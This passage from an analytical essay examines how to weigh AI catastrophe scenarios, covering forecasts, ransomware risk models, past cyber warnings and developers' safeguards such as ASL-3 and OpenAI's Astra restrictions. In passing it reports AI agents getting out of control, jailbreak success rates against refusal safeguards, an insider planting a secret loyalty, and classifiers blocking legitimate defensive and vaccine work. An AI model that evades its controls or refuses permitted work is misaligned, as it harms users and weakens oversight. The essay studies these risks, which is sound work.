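A good scenario shows what a disaster would depend on, including things that are easy to miss otherwise. The coding-agent story shows that a company is safer if the model that checks its code comes from a different developer than the model that writes it. The coup scenario shows that the need for thousands of people to cooperate is a safeguard, which a government could accidentally remove while trying to save money on staff. The botnet scenario depends heavily on how many household devices still have their default passwords. Britain has banned easily guessable default passwords, and internet providers helped contain Mirai by warning the owners of infected devices and restricting their access.

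These precautions, such as having a second model check a bank's code, are worth considering even if most of the story is wrong, including the year 2028, the Chinese officers and the nine months. Banerjee and Aarne's recommendations are modest compared with their story. They ask the US government for practice attacks on AI companies, voluntary security standards, a centre for sharing information about threats, and research programmes.

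The trouble is that the details that make a scenario useful also make it more convincing than it should be. Each added detail can only lower the probability of the whole story or leave it unchanged. In symbols, for any two events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

People often judge a scenario more likely when details are added to it. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked other forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension alone. The invasion gave them a reason for the suspension, which made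 the suspension easier to picture.

This is the *conjunction problem*. "A state gets a widely used AI model to write insecure code" is more likely than Banerjee and Aarne's version, because the general claim also covers other years, countries and methods. A reader who finds the Chinese operation convincing should not become more confident than the general claim warrants.

A well-known scenario can also affect how people explain ordinary events. In November 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a tech industry contact thought superintelligence might be responsible. Mullin himself was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigators traced the aviation problem to a router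 installation, while JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Microsoft a lack of network capacity.

Scenarios that don't come true are also difficult to learn from. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do. If he is right, a warning that leads people to take precautions may prevent the disaster it describes, and afterwards it will look much like one that was wrong from the start. To tell them apart, someone would have to check whether the precautions blocked a step that attackers were otherwise able and willing to take.

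## Forecasts, risk models and the record of past warnings

Insurers can estimate how many houses will burn down next year from how many burned down in earlier years. Researchers can't estimate the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic this way, because there hasn't been one. They can instead find a *reference class* of similar past events and start from how often those happened. They can also divide the event into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply, or they can ask well-informed people for a number. Most published estimates combine these methods, and all depend partly on somebody's judgement.

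A forecasting tournament is one way to make that judgement more disciplined. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited 170 people, half of them specialists and half *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made estimates, debated them in groups and revised them, then repeated this in mixed groups. One question asked how likely a genetically engineered pathogen was to kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the tournament's estimates probably the best in the world. They may be, but success at short-term forecasting is only indirect evidence that someone can tell a one-in-a-thousand event from a one-in-ten-thousand event.

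### Expert estimates of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published a study of AI and biological risk in 2025. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then answered again on the assumption that AI had reached particular abilities, and that governments and companies had taken particular precautions. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these results:

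| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for one year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for developers to keep the weights of leading models private and prevent jailbreaks. The other was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. The experts thought that AI could raise the yearly risk of such an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and that these safeguards could lower it to 0.4%. If the yearly risk stayed the same for a decade, the total risk would be about 3%, 14% and 4%, respectively.

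The experts gave a higher estimate in the second row of the table than in the third, which is odd. A high test score, as in the second row, is only a sign that AI might help someone in a laboratory, whereas the third row assumes that it has already given half of all non-experts a dangerous skill. Perhaps the experts reasoned that a model this good at virology would also help professionals. It is at least as likely that people can't reliably distinguish between 1.25% and 1.5%, in which case the general size of the increase matters more than the exact figures.

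Most of the experts expected AI to reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040. OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists on the test by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied a yearly risk of 1.5% once that happened. But the institute also asked forecasters about Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with 153 novices, in which AI made no clear difference to the main result. According to its follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results.

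Specialists had underestimated how soon AI would pass the written test, and forecasters had overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Together, these errors suggest that a test score is a poor substitute for watching people try the work. The superforecasters predicted the trial's results better than the experts in biosecurity and virology did. Forecasters also thought an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The smaller increase makes sense because laboratory work is only one stage of an attack. Their estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, but because they had read each other's answers, their agreement is not independent support for the estimates.

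Waiting until 2028 won't settle who was right about the epidemic. If none happens, estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% will both look sensible.

A second model, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers lone attackers and draws on historical cases and reference classes as well as expert opinion. It supposes that AI gives an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering the ability to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

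The figure of 12,000 deaths is an average over many years in which nobody dies and a few in which a great many do. Dividing it by the increase of 0.85 percentage points in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Someone who expected hospitals and public health agencies to limit an outbreak to 140,000 deaths would calculate a tenth of the expected harm from the same probability.

### SaferAI's model of ransomware gangs

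Cyberattacks happen often enough for researchers to use real data for more of the steps. In December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI published nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state that steals secrets, and each has the same basic form:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

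SaferAI's most fully documented model covers gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, copy their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The percentages below are a gang's chance of succeeding at each stage after passing the earlier ones. The last column assumes that the gang has unrestricted use of the best AI models of late 2025. SaferAI didn't ask for AI estimates at stages where gangs already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

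| Stage | Without AI | Range without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% | 66% |
| Running their own programs | 50% | 20–90% | 61% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | 76% |
| Finding the important systems and files | 85% | 70–95% | Not asked |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 70% |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 75–95% | Not asked |
| Keeping remote control | 90% | 80–100% | Not asked |
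| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% | Not asked |
| Encrypting files and blocking recovery | 80% | 60–90% | 82% |

Multiplying the figures for attacks without AI gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. SaferAI estimates that ten such gangs each make 200 attempts a year and that a successful attack costs about $0.8 million, which brings the total to about $102 million a year. Most of the damage is the victim's recovery cost of $650,000. The ransom averages only $165,000 per successful attack because about 70% of victims don't pay.

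The figure of ten gangs comes from a series of rough assumptions. SaferAI started with an estimated 700 ransomware groups and individual attackers. It then estimated what share of them were ten-person gangs, attacked companies of this size, both stole and encrypted data, and got in through a flaw in a public website or similar system. The plausible range was one to 40 gangs. The 200 attempts were a compromise between estimates of 150 (based on how much work a gang could manage), 350 (based on past successes) and 400 (based on how often its members would need a payment to stay motivated).

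SaferAI checked the result against outside data. If all ransomware attackers earned as much per person as these gangs, they would collect about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that the cryptocurrency analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This makes the overall scale more believable, but it doesn't show that each assumption is right, because one that is too high can cancel out another that is too low.

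To account for uncertainty, SaferAI ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing a value for every input from its plausible range. With the AI models of late 2025, the most likely damage was about $103 million a year, and the middle 90% of results ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With an AI system that could solve every task in the two hacking tests SaferAI used, the most likely figure was $196 million and the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. Comparing the $103 million with the $102 million estimated without AI is misleading because SaferAI calculated the lower figure by simple multiplication, not simulation.

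These AI estimates also came from a language model. SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert looked for implausible answers. Nine of the 43 human specialists SaferAI approached made their own estimates, but only for the ransomware model. They expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The specialists made mistakes too. One gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

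AI appeared to raise the damage in seven of the nine models and lower it in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates. This removed some of the very high values and lowered the average, so part of the apparent reduction in damage is a side effect of the method.

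SaferAI advises against using its models' exact numbers to make decisions. The models are more useful for showing where people disagree and which stages of an attack matter. For example, raising an attacker's chance of running programs from 50% to 61% increases the expected damage by 22%, whereas perfecting a stage that already works 90% of the time can add only 11%. The models leave out new defences and assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards, so new defences or stronger safeguards would reduce the totals.

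### How one guess changes the answer

The effect of each assumption is easier to see in a simpler, invented example. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has a 30% chance of succeeding at each, regardless of what happens at the others. The chance of completing the attack is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Multiplying the chances helps against the conjunction problem.

But the steps are probably linked, because a competent attacker does better at all of them. If anyone who reaches a later step has a 60% chance of completing it, the overall chance becomes 0.3 × 0.6⁴, or 3.9%, which is 16 times higher. There may also be many attackers. If each of *n* attackers independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

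| Assumption | One attacker | At least one of 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% at every step | 0.24% | 22% |
| One step raised to 60% | 0.49% | 39% |
| 20% at every step | 0.03% | 3% |
| 40% at every step | 1.0% | 64% |
| 30% at the first step, then 60% | 3.9% | 98% |

Two careful people could easily disagree about whether a step has a 20% or a 40% chance. If one of them chooses the higher figure at all five steps, their estimates for one attacker differ by a factor of 32. A writer can also make the danger look negligible by reporting the chance for a single attacker with unlinked steps, or certain by reporting the figure in the bottom right-hand corner of the table.

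The number of attackers deserves as much scrutiny as the steps. With ten attackers instead of 100, the 98% falls to 33%. Attackers aren't independent either, since a software update that blocks one may block everyone using the same method. In that case, the formula greatly overstates the danger from 100 attackers.

### Decades of "cyber Pearl Harbor" warnings

American officials have long warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a digital equivalent of Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in 1941. Lawson and Valeriano (2020), in *The Russian ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ That Wasn’t*, trace such warnings back to 1991. The best known came in 2012 from Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, who spoke of an attack that would "cause physical destruction and the loss of life" and paralyse the country. No such attack had happened when they wrote, although some people believed there had been two in the previous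 two months. One of the events called a cyber Pearl Harbor in late 2020 was the SolarWinds intrusion, a Russian spying operation that copied information from American government agencies but didn't destroy anything.

Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011) compares such scenarios with the historical evidence and argues that societies are more resilient than the scenarios assume. A later article of the same name uses research on wars, disasters and earlier technologies to argue that cyber-doom scenarios are unrealistic and continue an old Western fear of technology getting out of control. This criticism is strong against the assumption that a damaged network quickly leads to social collapse, but weaker against claims about financial losses, because a country can remain orderly while its companies lose billions.

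SaferAI acknowledges that its method copes poorly with rare, enormous losses. One example is NotPetya, which many people call the most expensive cyberattack in history. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to distribute software that permanently scrambled the data on infected computers. It spread beyond Ukraine within hours and disabled companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. That is roughly 100 times the $102 million in annual damage from the ransomware gangs in SaferAI's model, so a single event like this would dominate any average that included it.

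Both sides can find support in NotPetya. Maersk rebuilt most of its network in about ten days, and no country collapsed, which fits Lawson's view. Yet the damage spread far beyond the country Russia was attacking. Stanford FSI's *We Aren't Clashing into a Cyber Pearl Harbor* argues that the greater danger is a "Cyber Sarajevo", in which a minor incident accidentally sets off a chain of miscalculations between states. NotPetya spread out of control in roughly that way, but it didn't start a wider war. The hundreds of billions of dollars that Amodei mentioned in connection with an AI botnet would be at least 20 times the damage from NotPetya.

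### Aum Shinrikyo's money, intent and results

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest historical case of a private group that wanted mass death and had the resources to pursue it. Estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion. It had trained scientists and its own workspace, and the police largely left it alone for several years. In the early 1990s, it repeatedly tried to attack people with biological agents, but nobody is known to have died as a result.

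The cult did kill people with chemical weapons. It murdered eight with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, and in March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. It rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid, and the police arrested its leaders soon afterwards.

Anyone who had judged Aum in 1990 by its money, staff and intentions would probably have predicted far more deaths than it caused, which shows why money and intent should not be treated as ability. The case is also good evidence that a well-funded group can want the worst-case outcome, which is the first claim in a worst-case argument.

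How much Aum's failure should reassure us about groups with AI depends on why it failed. If its scientists mainly lacked specialist knowledge, a capable AI system might have corrected them. If the problem was clumsy laboratory work, haste and the need for secrecy, advice would have helped less. Both probably contributed, and a single case can't show how much each mattered. Hong and colleagues' trial is more informative about the first possibility, at least for novices using 2025 models.

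### The November 2026 outages

In November 2026, some people thought they were watching a worst case happen. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* listed reported faults at 13 technology, banking and aviation services within about a week. Nine of the organisations confirmed a problem, and none of them blamed hackers. The other four reports were based on user complaints, and two of those four organisations, both banks, said their systems were working normally.

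From late October, before the outages, social media posts predicted that people would lose power or internet access for up to 90 days. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the "Cyberapocalypse" on November 17* (2026) reports that some posts named 17 November as the date of a global cyberattack, and that users linked the rumour to the real outages once these started. The US government happened to be running a national test of its emergency alerts that day. People in the United States and Britain rushed to buy generators and emergency supplies, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026). Some suspected AI instead of hackers. A New Indian Express columnist wondered about "AI breakout shenanigans" in *Who's minding the tolling bells?*, and IBTimes UK reports that an industry contact of the US homeland security secretary suggested that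 AI tools might have overwhelmed older systems.

Investigators and companies reported much more ordinary causes. At Microsoft, a software bug dating from July combined with extra traffic from Teams and a shortage of server capacity. As servers failed, the system moved their users to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. Kiến Thức's *Ba sự cố liên tiếp làm rung chuyển hạ tầng số Mỹ* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding in under two hours. Microsoft found no evidence of a cyberattack or AI interference. The aviation failure began when a contractor replaced copper cables with fibre and connected a new router in Arkansas, which flooded the air traffic network with data. The regulator's figure for 13 November was 12,500 cancelled flights, and estimates for a longer period run to more than 19,000.

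AI may still have contributed indirectly to the wider problem. Security specialists say that AI models now find flaws faster than companies can safely fix them, and every hurried fix can break something else. 24 Канал's *Кібератаки, ШІ чи випадковість* reports that Microsoft released 1,400 security fixes in October 2026, compared with 170 a year earlier. Rushing out so many fixes makes accidental failures more likely in general, but it doesn't explain a badly installed router. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the channel that these were ordinary failures which happened to coincide.

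Such coincidences are less surprising than they feel. If 260 large organisations each had one newsworthy fault a year, at random times, there would be an average of five a week, and nine or more in the same week three or four times a year. A halt to all departures across the United States is far rarer than such a fault, but the list of nine also included half an hour of trouble at United Airlines and a maintenance problem at the National Security Agency. Once people were looking for a pattern, they counted smaller faults that they would normally have ignored.

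Even experts can initially mistake a fault for an attack. Lokmat Times' *Global outage was caused by internal error, not cyberattack* (2025) reports that the internet company Cloudflare did so in November 2025, when a fault in its own systems first looked like a massive attack. The opposite mistake, dismissing a real attack as a fault, is also possible. Around the time of the 2026 outages, criminals used software from the company Optimizely to put malicious code on popular websites, including those of the BBC and CNN. An outage should count as evidence about attackers only after its cause is known.

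Accidents are still useful evidence about recovery. Flights began to resume less than five hours after the aviation fault appeared, and Microsoft's outage lasted nearly a day. An attacker could make repairs harder by striking again or destroying backups, so these times are closer to the best case than the worst. But anyone who argues that one failure could leave the country without flights for months would have to explain why engineers could not restore service as they did in November.

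### What a clean record can rule out

People who warn about AI can reasonably answer the long list of disasters that didn't happen by pointing out that a record without disasters is weak evidence about rare events, even if the risk has stayed the same. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% every year, there would still be a 21% chance of 30 years without one. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's two main estimates, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, that chance would be 91% and 64%, so 30 years without a catastrophe barely help anyone choose between them. They are much stronger evidence against a claim that the chance was 20% a year throughout, because such a period would then occur only about once in 800 times.

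The record is even weaker evidence if attackers' abilities have changed. No AI model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network before April 2026, so the absence of such attacks in 2015 is almost no guide to whether they will happen in 2027. SaferAI's researchers describe a related problem in their own method. If nobody has attempted a certain kind of attack, the numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero. A forecaster then has to invent a starting figure, with no past attacks to check it against.

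This reply is a reason not to dismiss a warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is likely to come true. Someone could have said in 1995, 2005 or 2015, with some justification each time, that technology was changing too fast for the past to be a guide. The argument is more persuasive when the people making it identify which part of the calculation has changed and measure the change. One example is the fall in the cost of attacking a website to a few dollars or less. A large uplift found in a laboratory trial would be another.

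Other parts of the calculation have changed much less, and past rates still limit which estimates are plausible. Groups like Aum Shinrikyo have been very rare, so anyone whose forecast depends on 100 of them has to explain where they would come from. Engineers still repair networks and companies still restore their backups, so a forecast of permanent collapse has to include a reason they would fail. It makes sense to revise estimates of AI's hacking ability every few months, as new tests appear, but to keep estimates of the number of would-be mass murderers close to past levels until there is evidence that it has risen.

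## Restrictions justified by worst cases

AI developers and governments have had to decide what to restrict without reliable forecasts. In several of the best-known cases, a company acted because it couldn't rule out a danger that no one had yet shown to be real.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives the reason as "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI mainly feared that people would mass-produce convincing false text, and it based this fear on the quality of the model's writing rather than on any known plan to misuse it. The company published a much smaller model instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

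In May, OpenAI switched to a *staged release*, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the size of the full model, and the next was about a quarter. Selected research institutions, which could study the full model in the meantime, found that GPT-2's text could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect. This supported part of the original fear. But *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had released, and knew of five other groups that had already replicated the complete model. OpenAI released the full version in November 2019.

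The restriction denied most researchers access for about nine months. It's hard to say what it prevented. Perhaps nobody misused the smaller versions because they weren't good enough, or perhaps because few people wanted to. Either way, the five replications show that withholding the model could only delay a capable attacker. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can only progress sustainably if researchers consider how people might misuse what they release. OpenAI similarly expected staged release to become a foundation of responsible publication.

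### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it feared that someone would use the model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards. Anthropic's policy required them if a model reached a set level of ability or if the company couldn't show that the model was sufficiently far below that level. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the safeguards before they became necessary.

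One part of ASL-3 restricts what users can get from the model. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers and block a narrow range of material about weapons. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop *universal jailbreaks*, methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards, because an attacker would need help with a long series of tasks. It wasn't trying to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

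The other part uses more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. For example, two people have to authorise access to the weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and a thief could copy only one megabyte per second without setting off an alarm, the theft would take almost 12 days.

Anthropic designed this security mainly against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. That same month, it revised its policy so that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the weapons scenario required many people to have access to an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft. That reasoning suits the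 risk of amateurs with weapons, but it would be a poor guide to the risk of a secret loyalty, which a single insider might plant.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to add moderate computing costs and sometimes block legitimate questions. Its 2026 misuse report describes a bird flu researcher whom its safeguards limited to older models. That restriction may have obstructed either a weapons project or work on a vaccine.

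Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It kept them, and the question that had prompted them remained open. Anthropic (2026) explained the following February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results didn't establish that the risk was high, and a laboratory trial it had supported was also inconclusive. The protections began as a provisional precaution, but Anthropic's current policy commits it to safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3.

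### OpenAI's "High" ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each one requires. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" level in biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. In July, as a precaution, it treated its new ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

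OpenAI took the same approach to hacking. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI said it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High. The safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers to detect abuse, and investigations of suspicious accounts.

These measures mainly restricted customers, but the most prominent incident of the following months, the Hugging Face intrusion, began inside OpenAI. The company later said the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the intrusion. This is some evidence that the safeguards were useful, but it also means the company had planned more carefully for hostile users than for its own experiments.

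### What counts as dangerous

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the abilities they fear quite differently.

| Threshold | Attacker it assumes | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known types of chemical or biological weapon | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic damage |
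| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replace one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity | None stated | Develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions |
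| OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity | None stated | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

Anthropic specifies an attacker and, for novel weapons, harm comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds specify neither an attacker nor an amount of damage. This makes them easier to test, since OpenAI can check whether a model breaks into a hardened system, but a model can reach the Critical threshold even if nobody is likely to use it for anything worse than theft. In a worst-case argument, the rating is therefore evidence about an attacker's means, but little evidence about motive or recovery.

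Companies that set their own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic revised its definition for novel weapons in May 2026, and in June it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold. It said the revision was meant to make the definition match the feared threat more closely. That may well be right, but outsiders would find the June judgement easier to trust if the definition had stayed the same for longer.

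### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also gives the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason for slowing down.

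By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI therefore rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), a rating it had given no earlier model. Unlike the earlier precautions, this rating was based on an ability OpenAI claimed to have observed. Britain's AI Security Institute later also found strong hacking ability in Astra when it tested the model on a network with no human defenders.

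OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Approved defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version that refused more requests, and accounts OpenAI considered risky would face tighter limits. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker with five tries would succeed at least once 36% of the time against Astra and 93% of the time against the older model. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI can ban an account after the first few failures, but the calculation shows why OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone.

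Under the restrictions, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August. Its new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned users the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface would stop.

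In late September, after Astra's release, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months because of more incidents in which agents had got out of control. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, the company resumed training in October with stronger protections and with the models cut off from the internet. It also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By November, OpenAI was guarding against its own models as much as against criminals. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that month, it acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases.

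Meanwhile, OpenAI was giving selected defenders more powerful tools. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a few vetted customers and planned to extend access to all approved members of its Daybreak Red programme within weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had begun to fix. The model also helped them develop working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

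### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Restrictions can also loosen while models become more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026.

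Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards it had imagined for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve, a point for which it cited RAND's judgement that security against the top-priority operations of the most capable states is "currently not possible".

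Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is a worst-case argument for continuing, and the company admits that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

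Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and it has to catch up with them. Both promises apply only to models that are "highly capable", which roughly means able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model that could help someone make a novel biological weapon but fell short of that threshold would not trigger either promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company at the time.

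The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It chose instead to publish goals and grade its own progress on them, and to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders can criticise the company if it publishes a shortfall, but it isn't obliged to stop.

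### Profit, defenders and power

Some critics suspect that companies describe catastrophes to sell products or keep out rivals. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would create an anti-competitive "moat". Customers can also take a Critical rating as evidence that a model is extremely good at hacking, and OpenAI now sells such a model to the few customers it approves. But delaying a flagship model and paying for extra monitoring are expensive ways to advertise. On the concern about smaller rivals, Anthropic says regulators should choose which developers to cover in a way that spares small ones unnecessary work.

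Defenders have a more practical complaint. They need to find flaws before attackers do, but their requests look much the same to a classifier as an attacker's. OpenAI admits that its safeguards sometimes obstruct defensive work, and that Astra launched with more friction than the company ultimately wanted. In response, it vets defenders and gives them more access. In October and November, that helped browser and Linux developers, to whom OpenAI sent its findings. A small company that isn't in the programme and uses less well-known software has to hope that someone with access examines that software. The longer vetting takes, the more such defenders depend on OpenAI's priorities.

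Vetting also lets the developer decide who counts as a legitimate defender. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) argues that AI companies are building private arms-control systems accountable to no one outside them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and decades of expertise, but it can't require an AI company to share its test results. Sofi expects the private systems to fail under competitive pressure, and Anthropic's February revision gives that prediction some support.

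Anthropic has answered part of this objection with a rule that outside experts review some of its risk reports and publish any disagreements. When it introduced the rule, none of its models was capable enough to require a review, though it was running trials. It also recommends that developers of highly capable models prevent their own staff, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on how the models may be used. This would directly protect against the kind of coup Davidson describes, but it is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot promise to follow alone.

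### Laws and agreements that cite catastrophic misuse

According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act require leading developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. GovAI says these measures built on the companies' own policies. So the worst cases covered by law are partly the ones that a few developers chose to worry about.

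California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A disaster on the scale of NotPetya would easily exceed the financial threshold, but a year of ordinary ransomware attacks might not, because the damage is spread over many incidents. The EU's code covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

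These laws mostly require developers to plan, test and disclose. A developer can comply with SB 53 and still release a very capable model, so the law burdens users much less than the restrictions on Astra do. The protection depends more on what the developer's plan says and whether anyone checks that the developer follows it. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet about its results.

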